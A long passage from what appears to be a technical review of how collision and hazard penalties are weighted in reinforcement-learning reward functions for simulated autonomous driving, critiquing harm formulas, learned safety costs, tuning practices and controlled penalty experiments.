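The constant c is 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431 for a rear impact. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 80-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's Δv is 9.5 and the harm is 0.059. At 20 metres per second, the harm is 0.25, roughly four times as high. The car's own harm is about 0.013 at both speeds, barely above the 0.011 that the formula gives for no change in speed. These figures use c = 0 and speeds in metres per second, the unit the study uses elsewhere.

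Li and Okhrin list one set of coefficients for everyone, so the type of road user affects the harm score only through mass. The pedestrian hit at 10 metres per second gets the same score as an occupant of one of two cars of equal mass that collide at a closing speed of 19 metres per second. With a seatbelt and a crumple zone, the occupant would surely be hurt less. The score also has no unit, so a designer can't compare it with crash costs without another conversion.

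The probability estimate is also rough. Li and Okhrin forecast each road user's position, with some uncertainty, and check whether the outlines of two road users would overlap. If they would, the collision probability depends on the distance from the forecast position divided by the uncertainty. At a distance of zero the result is always 1, however uncertain the forecast is, whereas a real collision probability would fall as the uncertainty grew.

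*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent in CARLA to cross a junction while a cyclist runs a red light and other cars crowd it from behind and from the side. It also multiplies probability by harm, but defines harm as the change in speed of the agent's own car. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary car of the same mass at 10 metres per second, the harm is 5. If it hits a stationary cyclist at the same speed, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms, the harm is about 0.57. This definition ignores the cyclist's injuries, so the collision that is likely to kill someone counts about a ninth as much as the other.

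The collision probability is (1 − TTC/1.5)², where TTC is the time to collision in seconds. The probability is zero when TTC is above 1.5 seconds. The simulation runs at 20 steps per second, so a car that spends one second at a TTC of 0.75 seconds accumulates 20 × 0.25 = 5, the equivalent of five certain collisions, without touching anything. The sum is better read as time spent in danger than as expected harm.

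This design also penalises the same events twice. The reward subtracts 100 for a collision and 5 for each unit of risk. The safety costs add 50 for a collision and 5 per unit of risk, which the Lagrange multipliers convert into reward. A collision's effective penalty is therefore 100 plus an amount that changes throughout training. With a limit of 0.1 for each of the three road users and a cost of 50 per collision, the constraints allow one collision with each road user per 500 episodes, or a total of 0.6% of episodes. The trained agent collided in 9% of episodes, compared with 23% for the standard Lagrange method in the same deliberately hostile scene, though the two methods differ in more than how they rank road users.

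### Whether some people should count for more

Lian and colleagues give collisions with the cyclist extra priority because they are physically and ethically more severe. Each constraint has a starting score of 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for the car at the side and −2 for the car behind, and a formula turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1. With all multipliers at 1 and no immediate danger, the weights are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.12. The cyclist's constraint therefore counts 2.7 times as much as the side car's, which offsets only part of the ninefold gap in the harm formula. The preference weakens as the multipliers rise, and with all of them at 10, the weights are 0.91, 0.69 and 0.58.

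Li and Okhrin treat all road users alike in their risk cost, although their collision penalties are higher for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. They mention giving vulnerable people extra weight as an option.

A collision penalty might weight pedestrians more heavily than drivers for two reasons. The first is that the same collision hurts a pedestrian more, but a good harm model already includes this, so multiplying by a further factor for vulnerability counts it twice. The second is moral, since the pedestrian gets no benefit from the car's speed and didn't bring a heavy vehicle into the street. This could justify an extra factor even with a perfect harm model, but crash statistics can't determine how large it should be.

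Weights based on age or wealth are much more contentious. Richer people can pay more for safety, so basing values on each person's willingness to pay would value a rich pedestrian above a poor one. Using one value for everyone avoids this. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. PolicyRisk (2026) reports that the commission withdrew it in February 2026 over legal and fairness problems and returned to a single value for all ages, as other federal agencies use. The public doesn't agree either. Li and Okhrin cite the Moral Machine experiment, a large survey about unavoidable crashes, in which preferences such as sparing the young over the old varied widely between cultures. They argue that such dilemmas are rare, and that following distances and yielding do more to determine who gets hurt.

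Fairness between people can also conflict with overall safety. Li and Okhrin add three terms with equal weights: the average risk, the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Suppose two people have risks of 0.02 and 0.06. The average and the difference are both 0.04, so the first two terms add up to 0.08. If the car raises the first person's risk to 0.05 and leaves the second's unchanged, the average rises to 0.055 but the difference drops to 0.01. The sum falls to 0.065, although one person is in more danger and nobody is safer. Equal weights also don't give the terms equal influence. The worst harm isn't multiplied by its probability, so a possible harm of 0.25 adds more than the other two terms together in this example.

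The conflict between the car's occupants and everyone else may be smaller than it sounds. Li and Okhrin trained a selfish version whose risk limit counted only the risk to its own car. At the strictest limit, the version that counted everyone's risk imposed less risk on others (0.071 against 0.099) and was at less risk itself (0.029 against 0.041). At the loosest limit, the selfish version was at slightly less risk itself. These are averages over 75 simulated scenes, and results varied widely, so they mainly show that caution towards others needn't make the occupants much less safe.

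### Asking experts

Experts can rank hazards without giving them numbers, but a ranking alone doesn't determine the weights. If a collision is worse than a kerb strike, and a kerb strike is worse than a lane crossing, the weights could be 3, 2 and 1 or 10,000, 20 and 1, which produce very different drivers. Comparing whole drives narrows the range. If an expert would accept ten lane crossings to avoid one kerb strike, but not thirty, the penalty for a kerb strike should be between ten and thirty times the penalty for a crossing. Existing methods can learn a reward function from many such comparisons. Knox and colleagues caution that there is no apparent way to check the result without already knowing the right weights, though their own tests, such as the indifference point, can catch some errors.

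*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) learns a safety cost from an even simpler judgement, a yes-or-no label for whether a drive was acceptable. It learns the cost because a fixed one works poorly for driving. For example, leaving the lane slowly to avoid a pothole may be fine, but leaving it at high speed on a clear road is not.

Their network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the drive is still acceptable. The cost of a step is minus the natural logarithm of its factor. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.98, the drive has a 49% chance of being acceptable, and the costs are 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02. The second step therefore receives most of the cost, even though the label applied to the whole drive. To make at least 90% of drives acceptable, an ordinary constrained method trains the agent to keep the expected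 total cost below −ln 0.9, or 0.105.

Low and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated robot tasks, none of them road driving. A program generated the labels from a hidden cost with a limit of 25, usually at several checkpoints per run. With roughly 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs per task, average costs ended below the limit on all 12. They also flipped some labels at random in tests with only 1,000 labelled runs. With 20% of labels flipped, average costs exceeded the limit on three of four tasks, narrowly on two but reaching 49 on the third. They describe the method as robust to moderate noise, which is fair for most of these tasks, but the task that reached 49 was already over the limit with 5% of labels flipped.

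With these labels, an expert rejects a drive that scrapes a bollard just as they reject one that kills a cyclist, so the learned cost reflects how strongly a step predicts rejection, not how severe the harm is. Training also caps the cost of any one step at 7, which makes ratios like those in the table of crash costs hard to represent. Graded severity labels, which Low and colleagues suggest as future work, would suit driving much better.

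Their one test with human labels used a single annotator, who judged whether a running robot fell over. The agent stayed up in about 67% of test runs, compared with 50% and 33% for two other methods, with 30 runs each. A test with one annotator can't measure how far experts agree. Tests with random label noise can't stand in for expert disagreement either, because real disagreement is systematic. If half of a panel always accepts a rolling stop and the other half always rejects it, the method would learn a factor of about 0.5 and a cost of 0.69. That is more than six times the budget for an entire drive, so the agent would avoid rolling stops, as the stricter half wants, even though nobody chose to favour that half.

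## Tuning the weights in simulation

Most designers set their weights by the trial and error that Knox and colleagues found in their audit, and few take them from crash costs or expert rankings. They choose weights, train an agent in a simulator, count its collisions and completed trips, then adjust the weights and repeat.

Each pass through the loop takes a full training run. The driving policies in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* took about 20 hours each to train on eight graphics processors. At that rate, trying every combination of three values for each of five weights would take 243 runs and about 200 days. Designers therefore try a handful of settings or borrow weights that worked for someone else. For example, *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes its collision, off-road and goal weights from an earlier paper led by Daphne Cornelisse.

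### Why tuned weights don't travel well

Borrowing tuned weights is risky because they suit the set-up they came from. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed in experiments that designers can overfit a reward function to one learning algorithm and its hyperparameters (settings such as the discount factor). They also saw this overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards.

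Changing the discount factor γ changes how much a future collision penalty counts, even if the weights stay the same. A penalty of 10 for a collision 50 decisions ahead has a discounted value of 6.1 when γ = 0.99. Lowering γ to 0.95 reduces that value to 0.8, about an eighth as much.

The experts also tended to judge each action in each state separately, while the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, so they could easily overlook that small penalties for waiting can add up to more than the penalty for a collision.

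Training length matters too, since a car may crash often simply because it hasn't yet learned to brake. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested its agents at intervals during runs of 100 billion steps. The agents' at-fault collision rate against rule-based traffic did not improve steadily, so stopping at a different point would have changed how well the same weights appeared to work.

The traffic model can matter even more. The benchmark's simplest agent learned by self-play, in which one policy controls every car in the scene. Its collision and off-road weights were both 0.5, and reaching the goal earned 1. These are its at-fault collision rates against different traffic:

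| Other cars in the scene | 1,000 interactive scenes | 1,000 random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The self-play policy | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Rule-based drivers | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| A model that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Recorded cars that don't react | 21.2% | 9.5% |

A designer who tested only against the self-play policy would probably keep the penalty, while one who used recorded traffic would raise it. Recorded cars never brake for anyone, so the last row partly reflects their behavior as well as the agent's driving. But raising the penalty may not help much. A second agent, with a collision weight of 3 and extra terms for comfort and lane position, had an even wider gap between familiar and rule-based traffic. The extra terms make it impossible to isolate the effect of the heavier penalty.

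### Severity judgements in the yardstick

Tuning also needs a measure of which agent drives better, and any such measure contains judgements about severity. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, so all three count equally. In other scenes, the score depends on comfort and lane position.

In the interactive scenes with rule-based traffic, a cautious rule-based planner caused collisions in 1.7% of scenes and reached the goal in 24.8%, for a score of 24. The self-play agent caused collisions in 4.0% and reached the goal in 80.2%, for a score of 47. A designer who tuned for the score would prefer the self-play agent, even though it caused collisions more than twice as often. On nuPlan, a benchmark with different scenes and scoring, the planner scored 92 and a self-play agent scored 67.

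Tuning can only find weights that produce the behaviour favoured by the chosen standard, so it can't discover how bad a crash is. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a person's preferences as the standard and measures how well a reward function agrees with them. It warns that the result can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

The choice of test scenes also matters. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a hand-designed reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in the context the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer tuned the weights on roads without cyclists. Any penalty for passing a cyclist too closely would have produced the same driving there, so the tuned value is almost no evidence of what the designer wants around cyclists. Their method infers which true objectives are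 compatible with the designed reward, then plans cautiously in new situations.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looks for the gaps by choosing which scene the designer should examine next. In tests with a simulated designer whose true weights were known, this led to better rewards than choosing scenes at random or by difficulty. One scene that exposed a crash was a nearly empty road with two other cars, the kind of scene that choosing by difficulty would have missed.

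### Automated search

A program can do this tuning instead of a person. It proposes several reward functions, trains an agent on each, scores the agents, and makes new variants of the best reward functions. A language model can write the reward code, so the search can change the reward's terms as well as its constants.

*DriveVLM-RL* tested two such systems, Revolve and Revolve-auto, against its own method in simulated driving. Agents trained on their rewards had collision rates of 0.767 and 0.930, compared with 0.190 for *DriveVLM-RL*. One reward written by human experts did about as badly, at 0.817. The comparison shows that an automated search can end with a reward function under which the car crashes most of the time. It doesn't show that such searches must fail, and it comes from the developers of the winning method.

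A search can also pick weights that did well by luck. Suppose that 20 settings all have a true crash rate of 10%, and the program tests each agent on 100 trips. The best of the 20 will typically show a crash rate of about 5%. Testing the winner on new scenes corrects this error, but it doesn't correct a flawed measure of performance. A fast search makes that flaw more harmful because it tries many more settings than a designer with time for six runs, so it is more likely to find one that scores well without driving well.

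### Changing the weights during training

Tuning loops and searches usually keep the weights fixed within a training run. Knox and colleagues proposed a schedule that instead raises the collision weight towards its true value as the policy improves. Suppose the agent crashes on one trip in ten at first. A penalty of 10 then lowers its average return by 1 per trip. Once it crashes on only one trip in 1,000, a penalty of 1,000 lowers the average return by the same amount, so the agent has no more reason to freeze than before.

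The noise still grows. The standard deviation due to crashes rises from about 3 to about 32, and it is over 300 at a penalty of 100,000 with one crash per 100,000 trips. The schedule therefore helps more with freezing than with noise.

In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) tested a different kind of schedule in CARLA. Their agent trains in five stages, with longer routes and less tolerance for mistakes at each one. An episode ends after 7.5 seconds off the road in the first stage, but after only 0.9 seconds in the last. The weights on route following, traffic rules and safety rise, while the weight on progress falls. The safety term, however, mostly concerns choosing the right speed for a bend. The crash, timeout and red-light penalties are constants set by hand, at 60, 10 and 8.

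| | Stage 0 | Stage 2 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route length | 10–20 m | 40–70 m | 100–150 m |
| Weight on progress | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Weight on traffic rules | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Red-light penalty after weighting | 0 | up to 4 | 8 |
| Crash penalty | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Goal bonus on a route of middling length | 75 | 396 | 1,300 |

The last row follows from the paper's formula, in which the bonus grows with both the stage and the route length. It grows so fast that the penalties shrink relative to it. The penalty for running a red light is about 1% of the goal bonus in Stage 2 and 0.6% in Stage 4, although the weight on traffic rules has doubled.

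The change is larger for crashes. Suppose a car is stuck, which ends the episode without a terminal penalty, but it could try a manoeuvre that leads immediately to either the goal or a crash. Ignoring the smaller rewards, the manoeuvre is worth trying if its chance of success is above 44% in Stage 0, or above 4.4% in Stage 4. If the goal is five seconds away, discounting raises the Stage 4 threshold to about 11%. So for crashes, this schedule goes in the opposite direction from the one Knox and colleagues proposed.

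The schedule did help the car finish its routes. Saleem and Kim trained four versions and tested each on the same 100 long routes:

| Reward weights | Route length | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Scheduled | 99% |
| Scheduled | Long from the start | 90% |
| Final values from the start | Scheduled | 72% |
| Final values from the start | Long from the start | 55% |

Each row is a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance. The comparison covers success and route completion but not collisions separately, and the simulated towns had no other traffic. The fully scheduled agent still hit fixed objects in 1% to 25% of episodes, depending on the town, and ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met. Weak penalties may have contributed, but nobody trained a version with a heavier red-light penalty to test this.

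Their schedule also advances after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent has mastered the stage. Raising a penalty only once the crash rate has fallen would follow Knox and colleagues' idea more closely.

### Leaving the choice to the user

Multi-objective training keeps the objectives separate, so a user can choose between them after training. Surmann and colleagues built an agent that estimates a separate return for each of four driving styles: aggressive, comfortable, fast and efficient. Each training episode uses a random mix of style weights, which the network receives as input, so the user can later change the mix without retraining.

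The agent responded as intended. On a right turn at a junction, its sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 metres per second squared in the aggressive style and 0.9 in the comfortable style. But the user can't change the safety penalties, whose constants are the same for every style.

Although those constants are fixed, their effect varies slightly with the user's chosen weights. With all the weight on speed, six steps of driving can offset a gentle collision with a vehicle, but with all the weight on comfort, it takes nine. Asking for speed therefore slightly lowers the collision penalty relative to the reward for driving. Surmann and colleagues report collision rates averaged over all the styles, so it is unclear whether the faster or more aggressive ones lead to more crashes.

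### One policy for many weights

Reward conditioning extends the same idea to the hazard weights. At the start of each episode, the program draws a set of weights for each car from a range. It uses them to calculate that car's rewards and also gives them to the network as input. The network learns to drive under any weights in the range, so the designer can choose a behaviour after training by setting the weights given to the network.

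*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) used this method to train a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in Gigaflow, a simulator built for self-play. Training took ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. The policy achieved the best results at the time on three driving benchmarks without using any human driving data. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

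Varying the weights produces simulated drivers who range from reckless to timid, so the policy can't rely on everyone else driving as it does. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* presents this as a good remedy for the overfitting it found in ordinary self-play. But the 17.5-year figure was measured in traffic made up of copies of the policy, and the headline results combine conditioning with unusual scale, so they don't show how much conditioning contributed. *Pictura* (2026), a newer simulator that gives each car a camera-like view, also draws new values for most reward weights in each episode.

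Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. These are the main terms of their reward, where C is the sampled weight and v the speed in metres per second:

| Event | Reward | Range of C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 | fixed reward |
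| Hitting another vehicle | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road border | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating or braking harder than 3 m/s², per step | −C | 0 to 0.01 |

Each C is drawn separately. Waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit, so a crash at 10 metres per second with C = 1 cancels the reward from eight waypoints, or 40 seconds of driving. With C = 0.1, it cancels the reward from less than one. Waiting ten seconds at a red light delays about two waypoints, worth at most 0.5, so a car with a very low red-light weight can gain reward by driving through it.

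A collision also ends the car's episode if its collision weight is at least 0.5, and the same rule applies to the road border. Sisask and colleagues wanted to mirror real driving, where a crash ends the trip. The rule makes the effective penalty jump at 0.5, because the car then also loses all its later reward. If γ were 0.99, the lost waypoints would be worth roughly 0.5, so raising C from 0.49 to 0.50 would about double the penalty for a slow bump.

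#### How the weights changed the driving

Sisask and colleagues recorded how often cars with different weights crashed during the last tenth of training. Cars with very low off-road weights hit the road border more often, but the rate was flat above a weight of about 0.25. They suggest that hitting the border brings so little benefit that even a modest penalty outweighs it. This fits the proofs, in which raising a penalty above the threshold brings no further benefit. The rate didn't drop at 0.5 either, so ending the episode seems to have added little deterrence.

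Collisions between vehicles depended on both drivers. Pairs in which both cars had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Pairs in which at least one car had a weight below 0.1 made up about a fifth of all pairs but 49% of collisions. When one car had a low weight, the other car's weight made little difference.

Some of this pattern may come from the rule about ending episodes, since cars with weights below 0.5 stay on the road after a crash and can crash again. But if the pattern is real, a designer can't always bring a car's collision rate down to a chosen level by adjusting that car's penalty, because the rate also depends on drivers whose weights the designer doesn't control.

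*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* obtained three driving styles from one conditioned network. It gave the aggressive style a collision weight of 0.2, and the normal and cautious styles a weight of 3. The aggressive style crashed most, as expected. But the cautious style crashed slightly more often than the normal one, even though their collision and off-road weights were the same. The researchers think that hesitating in dense traffic can cause collisions.

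Weights of 0.2 and 3 also produce penalties that differ by less than a factor of 15, because the formula adds 0.1 times the speed to the weight instead of multiplying the weight by it. At 10 metres per second, the penalties are 1.2 and 4.0, a ratio of about 3.

### Choosing weights at deployment

Conditioning makes tuning much less work because the designer can test hundreds of settings on one trained network, running only some test drives for each. But someone still needs a criterion for choosing the weights the car will use on the road, and now makes that choice after training instead of before it.

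For their tests, Sisask and colleagues set every reward weight to its maximum. The agent's behaviour depends on the ratios between the weights, so this is not necessarily the safest choice. At the maximum comfort weight, two seconds of full braking incurs a penalty of 0.2, a tenth of the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second. Ignoring the reward lost when the episode ends, the agent would accept a 10% risk of that crash to avoid braking so hard. Setting the comfort weight to zero would remove this trade-off.

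The network has also had little training with all three weights near the maximum, because only one car in 1,000 draws collision, off-road and red-light weights all above 0.9. It may still generalise well from nearby weights, but a designer should test the exact weights the car will use.

The ranges limit which weights can be chosen later, so *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* argues that conditioning shifts the design work from choosing the weights to choosing the range and distribution they come from. In the Tartu reward, a crash at 20 metres per second counts three times as much as a bump at walking pace or less, whatever the collision weight, while the National Safety Council's costs put a death at more than 750 times a crash without injury.

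The car's response to a hazard can't be adjusted if the hazard has no weight. The Tartu reward has no term for yielding to pedestrians. The car stopped in 39% of 64 test scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them in 15% of scenes. The network has no input for making the car yield more often, so changing this would require a new reward term and another training run of eight to ten days.

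Some behaviour is also hard to put into a reward term. Sisask and colleagues haven't found a general rule that detects whether a car has yielded at a stop line, and suggest learning such behaviour from human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) add a small amount of human driving data to self-play so that the car learns conventions compatible with people. They consider extensive reward engineering and randomised training conditions brittle and labour-intensive.

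## Controlled experiments on penalties

Tuning usually changes several weights at once, so the result rarely shows the effect of any one penalty. A controlled experiment changes the penalties, holds as much else fixed as possible, and compares the resulting agents. All the experiments below took place in simulators.

### Replaying a training log without its penalties

Training an agent on the same experiences with and without a penalty isolates the penalty's effect. Irfan and colleagues could do this because their agent is tabular, meaning it stores one estimate for each combination of state and action in a table instead of using a neural network. They logged every update to the table during training, then replayed the log in its original order from the same starting table.

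They replayed the training in three ways. The full replay reproduces the trained agent exactly. The second leaves out every update in which the car caused an event on their hazard list. The third keeps those updates but removes the event penalties, so leaving the road still ends the run but no longer subtracts 100 from the reward.

Training went through six stages, from a straight road to the full loop with a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Each stage started from the previous stage's table, and each replay changed only one stage, so the effects of earlier penalties stayed in the table. These are the numbers of successful drives from 40 slightly different starting positions:

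| Stage | Share of updates with a hazard | Full log | Hazards left out | Penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task (last 1,200 episodes) | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the full task, removing the penalties from the last 1,200 episodes reduced the agent's successes from 33 to none. The agent left the road in all 40 failures.

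This is surprising at first, because a car that leaves the road still loses all the reward it could have collected afterwards. Part of the explanation may be that the agent never acts during a replay. In ordinary training, an agent that overestimates the value of a risky turn tries it, leaves the road and lowers its estimate. The replayed agent can't test its estimates this way, because it learns only from the log of what the original, penalised agent tried.

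Most of the removed penalties were also small. A car can collide or leave the road only once per run, so at least 98% of the 75,614 hazard updates in the full task were for minor hazards with a penalty of 1, such as a corner of the car over the edge of the lane. Without those penalties, the agent has little reason to keep away from the edge until it is about to leave the road. Because the replay removed all the penalties together, it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the penalty of 100 and how much from the penalties of 1.

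The effects are easier to separate for single decisions. In training episode 435, the car drove straight with the throttle open and left the road. In the same state, the trained agent prefers braking and steering left over driving straight by 6.14 points. If the replay skips that one experience, the agent prefers driving straight by 1.49 points. If the replay keeps the experience but removes its penalty, the agent still prefers braking and steering left, but only by 0.48 points. The penalty therefore accounts for 5.66 points of the 7.63-point change, and the ending of the run and the ordinary reward for that step account for the other 1.97. A penalty of 100 shifts the preference by only 5.66 points because each update moves an estimate only part of the way toward its target.

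Irfan and colleagues used this method to examine 47 decisions made shortly before a failure. For 25 of them, removing or neutralising a single logged hazard changed the trained agent's choice. They also let a failing agent drive up to such a decision and then handed control to the trained agent. The trained agent reached the goal in three of nine cases, but in none when they first removed the few experiences behind its choice. In the other six cases, the handover came only one to four steps before the car left the road.

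Leaving the hazards out reduced successes less than keeping them without penalties, with 27 successes against 9 in the loop and 32 against 10 in the pedestrian stage. An unpenalised hazard can mislead the agent, since clipping the edge of the lane at 5 metres per second then earns 0.9 per decision, the same as staying in the lane.

Irfan and colleagues caution that part of the effect may come from the number of edited updates, because they didn't edit an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, since the pedestrian stage had the smallest share of edited updates but dropped from 34 successes to 10, while the parked-vehicle stage had the largest share and had no drop in successes.

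#### What one table on one route can show

The replay is exact, so any difference between the tables comes from the edits and not from chance in training. This is an advantage over experiments with neural networks, where two runs with identical settings can produce quite different driving policies.

But Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, so the 40 starts test one table rather than 40 separately trained agents. Many of the agent's choices in the full task were also close to ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the best two actions, so small edits could change many of them. In a table, a penalty affects other entries only through later updates that connect them, whereas in a neural network it would also change the estimates for states that merely look similar.

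The most important limit is the fixed log. The experiment shows only that this agent needed the penalties in this log. An agent trained without penalties from the start would explore differently, and might learn to stay on the road just because leaving it ends the run.

### Training with a collision penalty of zero

*DriveVLM-RL* trained an agent without a collision penalty, and its collision rate still stayed low. The agent drove in a small CARLA town with 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles, and a collision ended the episode.

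The agent's reward at each step is the product of four factors between 0 and 1, for speed, lane position, heading and steadiness. The target speed depends on a safety score from models that compare images with written descriptions. A score of 0.25 sets the target at a quarter of the maximum speed. The speed factor is then 1 at the target, 0.75 at a standstill and 0.25 at full speed, so the agent can earn more reward by slowing down well before any contact.

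However, this reward is never negative, so an agent that typically earns 0.8 per step still loses about 80 points of discounted future reward by crashing if γ is 0.99. The experiment therefore can't support the claim in *DriveVLM-RL* that the semantic risk signal alone kept the agent safe.

Some evidence suggests that the risk signal helped. Without a collision penalty, the agent had the lowest rate of collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, of all the methods compared. But the methods differ in their whole reward design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the risk signal either.

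### Multiplying progress by penalties

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, made forfeited reward the main deterrent on purpose. Their agent receives

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

at each step. RC is the percentage of the route completed during that step, so a whole route earns at most 100. Each p is a soft penalty factor between 0 and 1:

| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
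| Away from the lane centre, outside junctions | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Speeding | falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Collision predicted within one second at current speeds | 0.5 |
| Uncomfortable acceleration, jerk or turning | between 0.92 and 0.5, depending on how many of six limits the car exceeds |

The last two factors apply for the next 500 steps (50 seconds). Six events end the episode: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, failing to stop at a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The terminal penalty T is 1 for collisions and red lights, and 0 for the other four.

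On a 1-kilometre route, the penalty T, 1 point, cancels the reward for 10 metres of progress. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that an untrained agent would not learn to stay parked. Ignoring the soft factors, an untrained agent that hits something after 30 metres scores 3 − 1 = 2 points, which is better than not moving. If T were 10, it would score −7.

T is also small compared with the future reward the agent loses by crashing. At 5 metres per second and ten steps per second, the car earns 0.05 points per step. With the discount factor of 0.99, the rest of a long drive is worth about 5 points, so a crash loses the agent about 6 points in total, including T. A near miss loses it about 2.5 points after discounting, because it halves the reward for 50 seconds.

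This reward fails the crash-versus-parked test from the audit of published reward functions because, without discounting, a car that crashes halfway scores higher (49) than one that never moves (0). Yet the final agent had far fewer collisions than the other reinforcement learning agents in the same tests.

#### The comparison with an additive reward

The controlled comparison is with the reward of Roach, a popular CARLA agent from 2021. Roach's reward adds up terms for how closely the car matches the speed, position and heading set by hand-written rules. Jaeger and colleagues trained agents on both rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small increments. They also varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps used for each network update.

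They tested the agents on 36 routes, each 1 to 2 kilometres long with 5 to 21 staged dangers. The results below are driving scores, CARLA's measure of route completion reduced by a factor for infractions, with 100 as the maximum. Each is the average of five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
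| Route completion with penalty factors | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Which reward looks better depends on batch size, a training setting unrelated to driving. A researcher who tested only the smaller batch would conclude, as earlier work did, that simple rewards don't give an agent enough guidance.

With each reward at its better setting, the scores are 38 and 34. Given five runs each and this much variation, the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. This is weak evidence that the simpler reward is better in itself, though there is strong evidence that the larger batch ruined training with Roach's reward.

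With the larger batch, the Roach agents got stuck standing still on many routes. A stationary car earns two of the rewards if it is in the right place and pointing the right way. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches reduce the random variation that helps an agent escape such habits. Another possibility is that training was too short. If the total stayed at 10 million steps, as their listed settings suggest, a batch four times as large meant a quarter as many updates. By the end of training, the agents had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer, which would fit either explanation.

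The experiment compares two complete designs, so it doesn't show how much the episode endings, the soft factors or T each contributed. Jaeger and colleagues never varied T.

The final agent scored 64, against 22 for Roach with its original training settings, and its vehicle collision rate on the benchmark's scale was 0.36, against 2.42 for Roach. That gap is weak evidence about the reward, because the final agent also had 30 times as much training and a much wider view of the road. With the reward unchanged, increasing the number of steps from 10 million to 300 million and the mini-batch size to 16,384 raised the score from 31 to 64.

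Changing what the agent could see also had a large effect. When Jaeger and colleagues widened the agent's view and stopped showing the planned route outside junctions, with every penalty unchanged, vehicle collisions fell from 1.41 to 0.91. The driving score also fell, from 41 to 31, because the agent took more wrong turns and completed less of its routes.

#### Waiting at green lights

Roach's reward also led some agents to stop at green lights. At a red light, the target speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly. An agent that sits through the green therefore loses only a little reward before the light turns red and it collects the full amount again, with no risk of a collision.

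Jaeger and colleagues show an agent doing this after about 2 million training steps. In many training runs, the agent eventually abandoned the behaviour, though traces of it remained. One fully trained agent slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 after passing it. They presume it was trying to catch the next red light.

A larger collision penalty would probably have made this worse, since driving on risks a collision and waiting doesn't. The route-completion reward removes the incentive to wait because a stationary car earns nothing and the total reward for a route is fixed.

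#### When the route ends before the episode

Rewarding only progress caused the opposite problem in nuPlan, the planning benchmark, where every simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier. The agent earned no reward after finishing, so a crash then did not reduce its total reward. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents drove aggressively for short-term progress and took less care to avoid collisions.

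One experiment added a bonus of 0.4 for every step the car survived and multiplied the rest of the reward, including any terminal penalty, by 0.4. This reduced the explicit collision penalty from 1 to 0.4, but the total loss from a crash could rise considerably because crashing also ended the survival bonus. A crash halfway through the 150 steps, for example, would forfeit 30 points of bonus before discounting.

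Another nuPlan agent trained on an additive reward, which replaced the factors for time to collision, comfort and speeding with separate terms weighted as in the benchmark's own score. With traffic that reacts to the car, this agent scored 93.1 out of 100, compared with 90.6 for the agent trained on the multiplicative reward. The additive agent had twice as much training, so the reward may not explain the whole gain. The collision score stayed at 97.1, while route completion rose from 91.3 to 93.6 and comfort from 88.6 to 97.1.

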